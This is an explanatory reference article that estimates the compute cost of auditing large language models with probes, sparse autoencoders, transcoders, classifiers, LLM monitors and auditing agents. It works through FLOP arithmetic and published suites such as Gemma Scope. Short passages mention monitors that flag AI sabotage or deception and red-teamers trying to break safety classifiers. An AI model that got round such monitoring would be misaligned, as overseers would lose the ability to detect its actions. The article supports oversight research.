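# What it costs to audit AI models as they grow and spread to more uses

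## The kinds of auditing tool and how their cost is counted

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically as the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Auditing is the attempt to find out what a model has learned, what it is currently doing, and whether any of that is dangerous or unwanted.

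An auditor can examine a model's behaviour, meaning the text it writes and the actions it takes, or its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally, layer by layer, for each token (a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one). Either way, the auditing tool is itself a program, usually another neural network, and uses computation of its own. Whether that computation is negligible or substantial depends on the tool, the size of the model, how much traffic the model handles and, to a surprising degree, what the total is divided by.

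### What the tools do

Auditors can use a dictionary of internal features to find which concepts a model represents, without knowing in advance what to look for. Individual neurons are a poor guide because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, ideally matches one concept. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer computes, and a cross-layer transcoder does this across many layers at once.

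Circuit analysis studies how the model arrived at a particular output. The analyst traces which components or features influenced which others between the prompt and the answer, then tests the proposed chain of causes, for instance by switching off one link and checking whether the answer changes. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering in general as breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. All three steps take computation, and a dictionary alone completes only the first.

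To build a probe, the auditor names a concept, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, collects labelled examples, and trains a very small classifier to recognise the concept in activations that the model has already computed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability. Probes can show whether a known concern seems to be present right now, but they can't detect concerns that nobody listed. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations, so a probe that fires doesn't show that the model is using the concept to make a decision.

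An external classifier is a separate language model that developers train to judge whether an exchange is harmful under a fixed set of rules. It reads text rather than the activations a probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several that the AI company Anthropic built to stop users from extracting weapons information. One of them, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, reads the much larger Claude Opus 4's replies along with the prompts that led to them. An earlier generation of these classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to serve the model they monitored.

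An LLM monitor does a similar job with a general-purpose language model that has had no special training. It follows written instructions to read a transcript, a model's reasoning or a list of actions, and to flag anything that looks like sabotage or deception. Auditors can change what it looks for by editing a paragraph of instructions. However, it can be expensive to run, because the monitor is often a fairly large model and may write out its own reasoning before reaching a verdict.

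Auditing agents look for problems that nobody has thought to test for, which is the most open-ended task in an audit. An auditing agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It questions the model under audit, forms hypotheses, runs experiments (sometimes using dictionaries or probes) and reports what it found. One investigation can involve a great many model calls, and its length is hard to predict.

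### The 6ND and 2N rules

The common unit of compute for all these tools is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. Most of the counting relies on two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). One run of a model over its input (a forward pass) takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that this takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the computer has to calculate corrections with respect to both the weights and the inputs. Together the two passes take about 6N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

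Both rules are still in use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) combines them into a single lifetime total, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also uses both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the first rule to companies that need to estimate their training compute, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. For those models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts only the active experts (*Estimation*, its method notes).

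DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked example, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek has released its parameters for anyone to download and has published the relevant figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and its main training run covered 33 trillion tokens. The sums that follow are calculations made for this reference:

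- Training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This leaves out the later rounds of training that turn the raw model into an assistant.
- Running: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 98 billion FLOP per token.

Mistakenly using the total parameter count in the formula would inflate both numbers about 33-fold and make any audit's compute look smaller by the same factor in comparison.

The 2N rule needs some care with newer designs, because a model may use different numbers of parameters for reading and writing. DeepSeek's next model, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. An agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes therefore averages about 18 billion FLOP per token, a little over half the figure for writing alone. Monitors mostly read, so one that takes in a long transcript and returns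 a one-word verdict uses almost all its compute at the lower rate per token.

Long inputs are the other complication. Each new token has to be compared with earlier ones, a step called attention, and that work grows with the length of the context. In the 2020 formula the extra term is small as long as the context is well under twelve times the network's width (the number of activations that each layer passes to the next). For a dense network 5,120 wide, the two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention takes 17 times as much computation as everything else. The Commission's annex restates the condition with the number of parameters in place of the width. That looks like a slip, since any billion-parameter model would meet it even at context lengths where attention takes most of the computation. Newer architectures have largely solved the problem. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,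 going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the computation needed to write a token by only a quarter. But an auditor who applies 2N to an older design with long transcripts can still badly underestimate the computation.

### Four parts of an audit bill

Since auditing tools are also programs that process tokens, the same rules price them. It helps to split the total into four terms:

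$$C_{\text{audit}} = B + kA + cQ + mI$$

B is the one-time cost of building a tool for a model. A is the cost of adapting the tool once, either to a new version of the model or to a new domain such as medicine or another language, and k is the number of adaptations. The third term is the cost of routine monitoring, at c FLOP for each of the Q tokens the model handles. I is the average cost of an on-demand investigation, and m is the number of investigations.

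For any tool that reads activations, the building term B depends on model size N, because collecting activations requires running the model. Collecting them from S tokens takes 2NS FLOPs, which is S/(3D) of the 6ND used in training, so the share does not depend on model size. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, collecting activations from a billion tokens would take about 0.001% of the training compute. Training the tool takes additional compute, and for a large dictionary this can be more than collecting the activations takes. The compute needed to build an external classifier depends on the classifier's own size and hardly at all on N, and an LLM monitor takes almost no compute to build. B does not depend on traffic for any of these tools.

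The number of domains affects cost through adaptation. Suppose a company releases five versions of a model and serves twenty domains. If every version needs its own adaptation in every domain, k is 100. If work done for a domain carries over from one version to the next, k is closer to 25. Which figure is more accurate depends on how well tools transfer, an empirical question that the formula doesn't settle. For a model with many uses, the answer could make this term either trivial or dominant. If an adaptation needs fresh activations, its cost also depends on N.

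Routine watching is the only term directly proportional to traffic. If a separate model with M active parameters reads each token once, c is 2M and the overhead relative to the model it watches is M/N. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reading everything that passes through DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the overhead is 8/49, or about 16%. This percentage falls if N grows while M stays fixed. It is less clear whether M can stay fixed, since a small monitor may lose the ability to follow what a much more capable model is doing. A linear probe needs far less compute. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide for that model, gives its layer size as 5,120. At that width, a probe on one layer needs about 10,000 FLOP per token. The model uses 32 billion FLOP for each token it writes, roughly three million times as much.

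The cost of investigations depends on the number of questions that come up, m, and how hard they are. More traffic raises m indirectly by producing more flagged cases, and new domains raise it because each brings its own failures. The audited model's size affects the cost when an investigation has to rerun that model or trace its internals. Otherwise, the cost depends on the size of the investigating agent.

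### Choosing the denominator

People usually quote audit costs as a percentage, which can mean very different things depending on the denominator. By the 2N rule, an auditing programme in which agents the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro process a trillion tokens in total would take 9.8 × 10²² FLOP. The table, again a calculation made for this reference, compares that figure with three denominators. The small model is one of the European Commission's worked examples. The serving figure assumes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles 100 trillion tokens every three weeks for a year, and that every token takes the full 2N FLOP.

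| Denominator | Size (FLOP) | Share taken by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ | 27% |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.06% |

The traffic assumption is high but plausible. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens less than three weeks after launch, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Google was processing nearly 32 billion API tokens a minute across all its models by October. Token counts somewhat overstate the computing work, because providers store and reuse computation for text they have already processed.

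*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) models lifetime compute as a one-time amount for training plus an amount for serving that is proportional to the number of tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as serving (6 versus 2 operations per parameter), so the two amounts are equal once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is 99 trillion tokens, or under three weeks of use at Neon's rate. A little-used research model may never handle that many, so it is natural to compare the compute for its audits with the compute for its training. An audit that a large company would barely notice can take a sizeable part of such a model's budget.

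An audit's compute as a share of training compute depends on how much data the model was trained on, even for models of the same size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the usual recipe for getting the most out of a fixed amount of training compute calls for roughly 20. Training therefore took about 94 times the compute that the recipe implies for a model of its size, which makes any audit's share of training compute about 94 times smaller.

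*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports, with some hedging, that deployment usually uses more compute than training on commercial frontier systems. Measured in money, however, training can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on running them in 2025. Much of this difference probably comes from what "training" includes. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion as research and development compute, which also covers experiments and abandoned runs. At the three companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison, final training runs were a minority of research and development compute spending. At any of those three, an audit costing 1% of that budget would cost more than 2% of what the final runs cost.

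For a one-time tool, the cost of the final training run is a reasonable comparison if the tool serves only that model. For a tool that runs on live traffic, the fair comparison is the cost of serving the same tokens, which is changing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that each unit of computing now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work. An unchanged monitor that did not become cheaper at the same pace would take up a growing share of the bill.

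### What FLOPs leave out

FLOPs are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict an auditor's bill well because they leave out other expenses, most obviously memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion parameters per token, but all of its parameters have to be available, and they take up about 511 gigabytes. vLLM recommends at least 614 gigabytes of memory, which in practice means a machine with several top-end chips. An auditor using the model as a monitor needs that machine whether the monitor checks a billion tokens a day or a thousand, so light use costs much more per token.

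Saving activations also takes storage. One layer 5,120 wide, at two bytes per number, needs about 10 kilobytes per token, or 10 terabytes for a billion tokens. An auditor can avoid storing the activations by recomputing them each time, which takes 2N FLOP per token.

Converting FLOPs to chip time is also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' theoretical speed. The FLOP count for the same audit can itself differ fourfold, depending on how numerical precision is treated. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whereas DeepSeek, in one of its own comparisons, counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers.

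The formula does not include delay. A classifier that must approve text before the user sees it can slow every reply, even when its share of the computation is small. Running the same classifier on the previous day's logs causes no delay, but it is then too late to block any of the replies.

Audits also take human time. Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's newer classifiers. Someone also has to decide what a flagged conversation or an agent's findings mean. Chips get cheaper per operation each year, but there is no similar reason to expect an expert reviewer's hour to get cheaper.

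## Training dictionaries of a model's internal features

Dictionaries cost the most to build of the tools that read activations. A probe for one layer has a few thousand parameters. Some of the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 have nearly a billion parameters each, and each covers only one of the model's 42 layers. Whether auditors can afford dictionaries for much larger models depends on how fast the work of training dictionaries grows compared with the work of training the model. Estimates of this are fairly encouraging, but actual costs have been many times higher than the simplest estimate.

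### From text to dictionary

The auditor first runs the model over a large body of text and records its activations at chosen points, usually in the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. For Gemma 2, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024, *Gemma Scope*) used text like the data that Google had trained the first Gemma models on. They skipped padding and the markers that open and close a document, and collected activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary.

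This step is cheap because the model only has to read text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering account from an interpretability company, explains why. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. An auditor who wants activations from the model's own answers can generate the answers beforehand and feed them back in as text, although somebody still has to pay for generating them once.

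Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk at 32 bits per number. Eight billion tokens from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 110 terabytes. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and a team that trains many dictionaries on the same data would otherwise regenerate them many times. Reading the activations back fast enough is harder, because an SAE is a very shallow network that processes data quickly. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 latents. At that rate, about 91,000 tokens a second, and at 14 kilobytes per token, the disks have to supply 1.3 gigabytes a second for a single dictionary. The team therefore had servers read each stretch of data once and share it among several training jobs.

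Compression also reduces storage. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a free software library for this kind of work, cut the stored activations for one training run from about 20 terabytes to 4, mostly by rounding each number to 8 bits. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

A team without enough disk space to store activations can train on them as the model produces them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, did this for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They kept at most 512 randomly chosen tokens from each sequence, so that every training batch would mix tokens from many documents. As a result, the model had to process more text than was used to train the dictionary.

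Next comes the SAE itself. Suppose the activations at the chosen point form a list $\mathbf{h}$ of $d$ numbers, and the dictionary is to have $n$ latents, with $n$ much larger than $d$. The encoder turns the activations into latent strengths, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of the activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

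Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, so the decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of these directions. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the JumpReLU version that Lieberum and colleagues used, each latent has its own learned threshold and is inactive below it. In the TopK version, the SAE keeps only the $K$ strongest latents for each token.

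Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. A higher penalty gives shorter lists of latents, which are easier to read, but worsens the reconstruction. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so the second part is unnecessary.

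To check the SAE, the team measures how much of the variation in the activations it fails to reproduce. The team also replaces the running model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues ran these tests on about two million tokens, far fewer than the billions used in training. They caution that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

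More thorough tests can take far more computing time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 small SAEs took about 84 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, while evaluating them took 500 to 650. Evaluation took longer mainly because it involved running six tests on each of 244 snapshots saved during training. Even so, each snapshot took between two and three hours to evaluate, close to the three hours it took to train one of the SAEs on 300 million tokens. For an SAE trained on billions of tokens, the same tests would be a much smaller share of the total computing time.

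### The cost as a share of training the model

The 2N and 6ND rules are enough to price the whole pipeline. For a model with $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens of text:

- Capture takes one forward pass per token, or $2NT$.
- An SAE has $nd$ weights in its encoder and $nd$ in its decoder, so training it takes $6 \times 2nd \times T = 12ndT$.

To compare the two terms, it helps to write $N$ in terms of width. In a standard transformer, the design behind almost all language models, each layer has about $4d^2$ weights for attention and $8d^2$ for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. With $L$ layers, $N \approx 12Ld^2$. If the dictionary has $x$ times as many latents as the layer has activations, so that $n = xd$, then one dictionary on every layer takes

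$$L \times 12(xd)dT = x \times 12Ld^2 \times T \approx xNT$$

Adding capture gives $(2 + x)NT$. Training the model on $D$ tokens took $6ND$, and the model's size cancels out of the ratio:

$$\text{share of training compute} \approx \frac{(2 + x)\,T}{6D}$$

With an expansion factor $x$ of 32 and a thousandth as much text as the model trained on, the share is 34 × 0.001 / 6, or about 0.6%. Expansion factors of this size are realistic. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for every layer of seven Alibaba models, uses a factor of 16 for most of them and also offers dictionaries with a factor of 64 for the two mixture-of-experts models. With the same proportion of text, those factors give shares of 0.3% and 1.1%.

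So dictionaries for a model a hundred times larger take a hundred times more computation per token of text, but remain the same fraction of the model's training computation. The share rises only if larger models need a higher expansion factor, or more text relative to their own training data. The main threat to this conclusion is the evidence on how many latents larger models need. The amount of text looks less worrying. A thousandth of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on is 33 billion, about twice the 16 billion that Lieberum and colleagues used for their largest dictionaries. With 16 billion tokens and $x$ still at 32, the share would fall below 0.3%.

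*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the compute for SAEs with the same formula, before the simplification of $N$. Its worked example uses a 7.6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers of width 3,584 and 380 million tokens of text. The total is 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with about 8,000 latents per layer and 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with about 32,000. Quadrupling the dictionary size only about doubles the total because capturing the activations takes the same compute either way. The simplification is rough for this model because $12Ld^2$ is 4.3 billion rather than 7.6 billion, so the $(2 + x)$ version overstates the compute for training the dictionaries by about three quarters.

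Lieberum and colleagues' timings offer another check. For their batch of 4,096 tokens and 131,000 latents, $12nd$ per token gives a total of 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. They report that the chips ran at 50.8% of their theoretical speed. Combined with their timings and Google's listed peak for the TPUv3, that gives almost the same total. They must have calculated the percentage from their own operation count, so the agreement shows only that they count operations the same way. The factor of 12 is a little high because an SAE doesn't need to pass corrections back to its inputs, which saves about a sixth of the operations.

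Whether training or capture takes more computation depends on how many layers have a dictionary. With a dictionary on every layer and $x$ at 32, training takes 16 times as much computation as capture. With a dictionary on only one layer of a 60-layer model, capture takes about four times as much as training. An auditor who only needs a middle layer can stop the forward pass there, which saves about half of the capture computation.

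All of this assumes that the SAE learns from recorded activations. Some researchers instead replace part of the model with the tool's approximation and train the tool on how the model's output changes. This can make the tool more faithful, but each training step then requires running the model forwards and backwards, and stored activations no longer help. *Transcoder Adapters* describes a tool of this kind, which imitates how fine-tuning changed a model. In the example above, with 8,000 latents per layer, training it takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, five times as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) limit the extra compute by training on recorded activations first and using the more demanding method only briefly at the end, on a few selected dictionaries.

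### What Google DeepMind's two suites cost

The best-documented figures are for the original Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024. According to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the project used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. Google trained the 9B model partly on another model's predictions, and the 15% figure doesn't count the compute that produced them as part of the 9B model's training.

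Fifteen per cent is about 25 times the worked example above, even though the settings were similar. The wider dictionaries on the 9B model had an expansion factor of about 37 and trained on 8 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the model's own training data. The difference comes from how many dictionaries the team trained. The table below is a calculation made for this reference. It applies $12ndT$ to the published list of dictionaries, and assumes that Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens and that each dictionary came in five versions with different numbers of active latents. (The full release has over 2,000 SAEs, and just over 400 without those variants.)

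| Dictionaries trained | FLOP | Share of Gemma 2 9B's training |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer of the 9B model, 131,000 latents each | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| The same at three points in each layer | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3% |
| The same in five versions | 2.8 × 10²² | 6% |
| Everything, including other widths and the 2B and 27B models | 5.8 × 10²² | 13% |

The 13% total is close enough to 15% to suggest that the formula works and that the table accounts for most of the compute. Test runs and abandoned attempts could easily make up the rest. The few very wide dictionaries, with a million latents each, used a surprisingly large share of the compute. They account for about 4 of the 13 percentage points, though they cover just three layers each of the 2B and 9B models.

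Google DeepMind was building for outside researchers with many different questions, so it made sense to offer a choice of widths and sparsity levels. A company auditing its own model could manage with fewer, but it probably couldn't get down to the figure in the first row, because nobody knows in advance which setting will show the features that matter. Training dictionaries for a planned audit is therefore likely to take between half a per cent and several per cent of the compute used to train the model.

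The second suite followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders as well as SAEs, and versions for the chat models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first suite, and over a trillion trained parameters.

The announcement does not give this as a share of training compute, but a floor is easy to estimate. If each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most of the wider ones in the first suite were, training a trillion parameters would take 6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 2% of the compute for training Gemma 3 27B, assuming 14 trillion tokens of training data. The true figure could be well above this, since "over a trillion" is a minimum.

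Storage grows more slowly with model size than computation does. The number of activations per token is proportional to $Ld$, while the computation per token is proportional to $Ld^2$. Doubling a model's width therefore doubles the storage but quadruples the computation, if the number of layers and the amount of text stay the same. Storage is still a serious obstacle for outsiders. A university group might get enough chip time to train a few dictionaries on a 27-billion-parameter model, but very few could get 110 petabytes of storage.

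Small projects show that cost also depends heavily on engineering. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B took 116 hours of time on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The same recipe took 352 hours on the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though it should have taken less time based on the number of operations.

### Capturing activations from a trillion-parameter model

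Gemma's largest models are small by current standards. Goodfire recorded residual stream activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, for 3 billion tokens. Ten machines, each with eight GPUs and processing 14,000 tokens a second, finished in about six hours. The activations took up 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire then trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model while it reasoned.

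To reach this speed, Goodfire modified SGLang, a free program for serving large models to users. Such programs are fast because they merge requests from different users, split long documents into chunks and spread each layer over several chips, but this scrambles the activations. Goodfire's code copies the activations to a spare area of the GPU's memory so that the model can keep running, moves them to disk in the background, and later works out which token of which document each belongs to. It records them just after the chips combine their partial results, so it doesn't have to assemble the pieces. Goodfire estimates that a more naive method would have taken most of a week on the same hardware.

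According to Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), the base model has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The following sums are calculations made for this reference, and they ignore the later training that turned the base model into a reasoning model:

- Training: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Capture: 2 × 32 billion × 3 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0065% of training.

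The share is probably higher when measured in chip time. Goodfire's run used 480 GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged about 110 trillion useful operations a second. On chips with a peak of around a thousand trillion, that is 11% of theoretical speed, whereas large training runs typically reach 30–50%. Correcting for this would raise the share to roughly 0.02–0.03%.

Capturing every layer would take hardly any more arithmetic, because the model computes all of its layers anyway, but it would take much more disk space. *Kimi K2.5*, a page of technical notes on a later model with the same backbone, lists 61 layers. Storing all of them for 3 billion tokens would take about 2 petabytes at Goodfire's compression. Training a dictionary for each layer, with an expansion factor of 32, would bring the total to about 0.11% of the compute used to train the model.

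However, three billion tokens may not be enough. Goodfire calls its run an initial pass and says that a model of this size needs billions of tokens, though tens of millions can be enough to train a useful SAE for a smaller model.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

When each layer has its own dictionary, a concept that persists across layers can appear as a separate latent in each one, which makes it harder to trace how the model reached an answer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this duplication. Each of its latents reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single latent can represent the concept across layers.

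A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of decoder weights for every pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ such pairs, so the transcoder has that many decoders plus $L$ encoders, each with $nd$ weights. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, need $L$ encoders and $L$ decoders. The cross-layer version therefore has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters, and training takes more computation by the same factor if no multiplications are skipped.

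Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B has 32,768 latents for each of the model's 36 layers. The layers have a width of 4,096, so the expansion factor is only 8. By the formula, the transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as Qwen3-8B. Separate transcoders of the same width for each layer would have under 10 billion in total.

This breaks the rule that relative cost doesn't depend on model size, because larger models usually have more layers. The share of training compute becomes

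$$\frac{\left(2 + x\,\frac{L+3}{4}\right)T}{6D}$$

With $x$ at 32 and a thousandth of the training text, as before, the share is 5% for a 36-layer model and nearly 9% for a 61-layer model.

Almost all of those multiplications are by zero. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, only 360 of nearly 1.2 million latents are active for any token. A sparse kernel is low-level code that looks up the decoder weights of the active latents and skips the rest. This removes almost all of the decoder's arithmetic, so most of what remains is in the encoders, whose number grows in proportion to the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues describe the computation as growing with the square of the number of layers if done naively, and roughly linearly with sparse kernels. According to their appendix, though, the kernels suit dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents, and the team found no benefit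 in extending them to its JumpReLU dictionaries at the scale it was using.

Skipping the inactive latents in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder should in theory cut the number of operations about 19-fold, but on 128 GPUs it made each training step only about 1.6 times faster. This is probably because the chips still have to store, move and update 94 billion parameters, however few of them any one token uses. Rearranging which chip holds which weights had already nearly halved the step time. Together, the two changes cut the step time from 1.03 seconds to 0.36, a 2.9-fold speed-up. They would reduce the full run on 3.2 billion tokens from 14,000 GPU-hours to about 4,900.

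Sparse kernels are also slower than ordinary multiplication when many latents are active, as they are early in training. Draye and colleagues measured the crossover at about 20 active latents for an expansion factor of 8 and about 100 for a factor of 32. Their software starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to sparse kernels once the count falls far enough. They used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. By the formula above, that transcoder has about 20 billion parameters.

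Failed attempts raise the cost because each is a full training run. With JumpReLU, a team sets a penalty and finds out only at the end how many latents are active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 and got 452, and 41% of the dictionary never fired in the final check. Their method picks the 360 strongest latents across all layers at once. It left only 3% of the dictionary unused and reconstructed the model's computation better, although 27% of the variation remained unexplained. Getting the intended number of active latents on the first run could save more than a faster kernel does.

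The parameters take up memory that no kernel reduces. During training, a computer typically stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per value, 94 billion parameters need about 1.5 terabytes, or 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting activations. Zhuo and colleagues write that the cost of training kept them from going larger. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, its multi-layer dictionaries cover four selected layers.

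## How large the dictionary must become as the model grows

Under the fixed-ratio formula, dictionaries take the same share of training compute at every model size if the expansion factor and the proportion of text stay the same, though it is not obvious that both can. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the relative cost of training dictionaries grows more slowly or faster than the model. They also noted that nobody had publicly tried to decompose every set of activations in a model, so even the relative cost at a single size was uncertain.

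The evidence suggests larger models need a higher expansion factor. How much that matters depends on what an auditor wants the dictionary for.

### Larger models need more latents for the same error

The first direct evidence came from OpenAI, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, in increasing sizes up to GPT-4 itself (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). With 32 active latents per token, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The scaling exponent was also worse for the larger models, meaning that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

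A more recent study, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026), found a similar pattern with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The dictionary for the 1.7-billion-parameter model reproduced up to 79.6% of the variation in its activations, while the one for the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced only 74.3%.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops falling grows as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The compute for each token is proportional to $n$, so total training compute grows as about $n^{1.65}$. Doubling the dictionary takes about 3.1 times as much compute, and making it ten times larger takes about 45 times as much.

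The researchers warn that this trend must end, because if text keeps growing more slowly than the dictionary, the average latent will eventually have almost no examples to learn from. Once the trend ends, text must grow at least as fast as the dictionary, so each doubling of the dictionary multiplies the cost by at least four.

Koriagin and colleagues found that the training data needed grows roughly in proportion to dictionary size, but only for distinct activations. In their experiments on Llama-3.1 8B, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed 20–40 million distinct activations, and one with 128,000 latents needed 160–320 million. Beyond that, reusing activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones and cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Reuse can also save compute. For a single layer of a 60-layer model, where capturing activations takes about four times as much compute as training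 the SAE, reusing each activation eight times would cut the total by about 70%. Reuse doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the SAE itself, which is the larger part of the total when every layer has a dictionary.

These results are enough to work out when the relative cost would rise. The following is a calculation made for this reference. Suppose that the number of latents needed for a given error grows as $N^a$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and that depth and width grow together, so that width grows as $N^{1/3}$. The expansion factor then grows as $N^{a-1/3}$ and the text for the SAE as $N^{0.65a}$. With $D$ tokens of training data for the model, the share of training compute grows as

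$$\frac{N^{a-1/3}\times N^{0.65a}}{D} = \frac{N^{1.65a-1/3}}{D}$$

If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, the share stays constant when $a$ is about 0.81. If they train larger models on the same amount of data, the share stays constant only when $a$ is about 0.20.

The Qwen3 results give a rough idea of $a$. On Llama-3.1 8B, each doubling of the dictionary explained about 2 to 3 more percentage points of the variation. At that rate, closing the 5.3-point gap between the two Qwen3 models would take 3.4 to 6.3 times as many latents, and the larger model is 4.7 times the size of the smaller. That puts $a$ between about 0.8 and 1.2.

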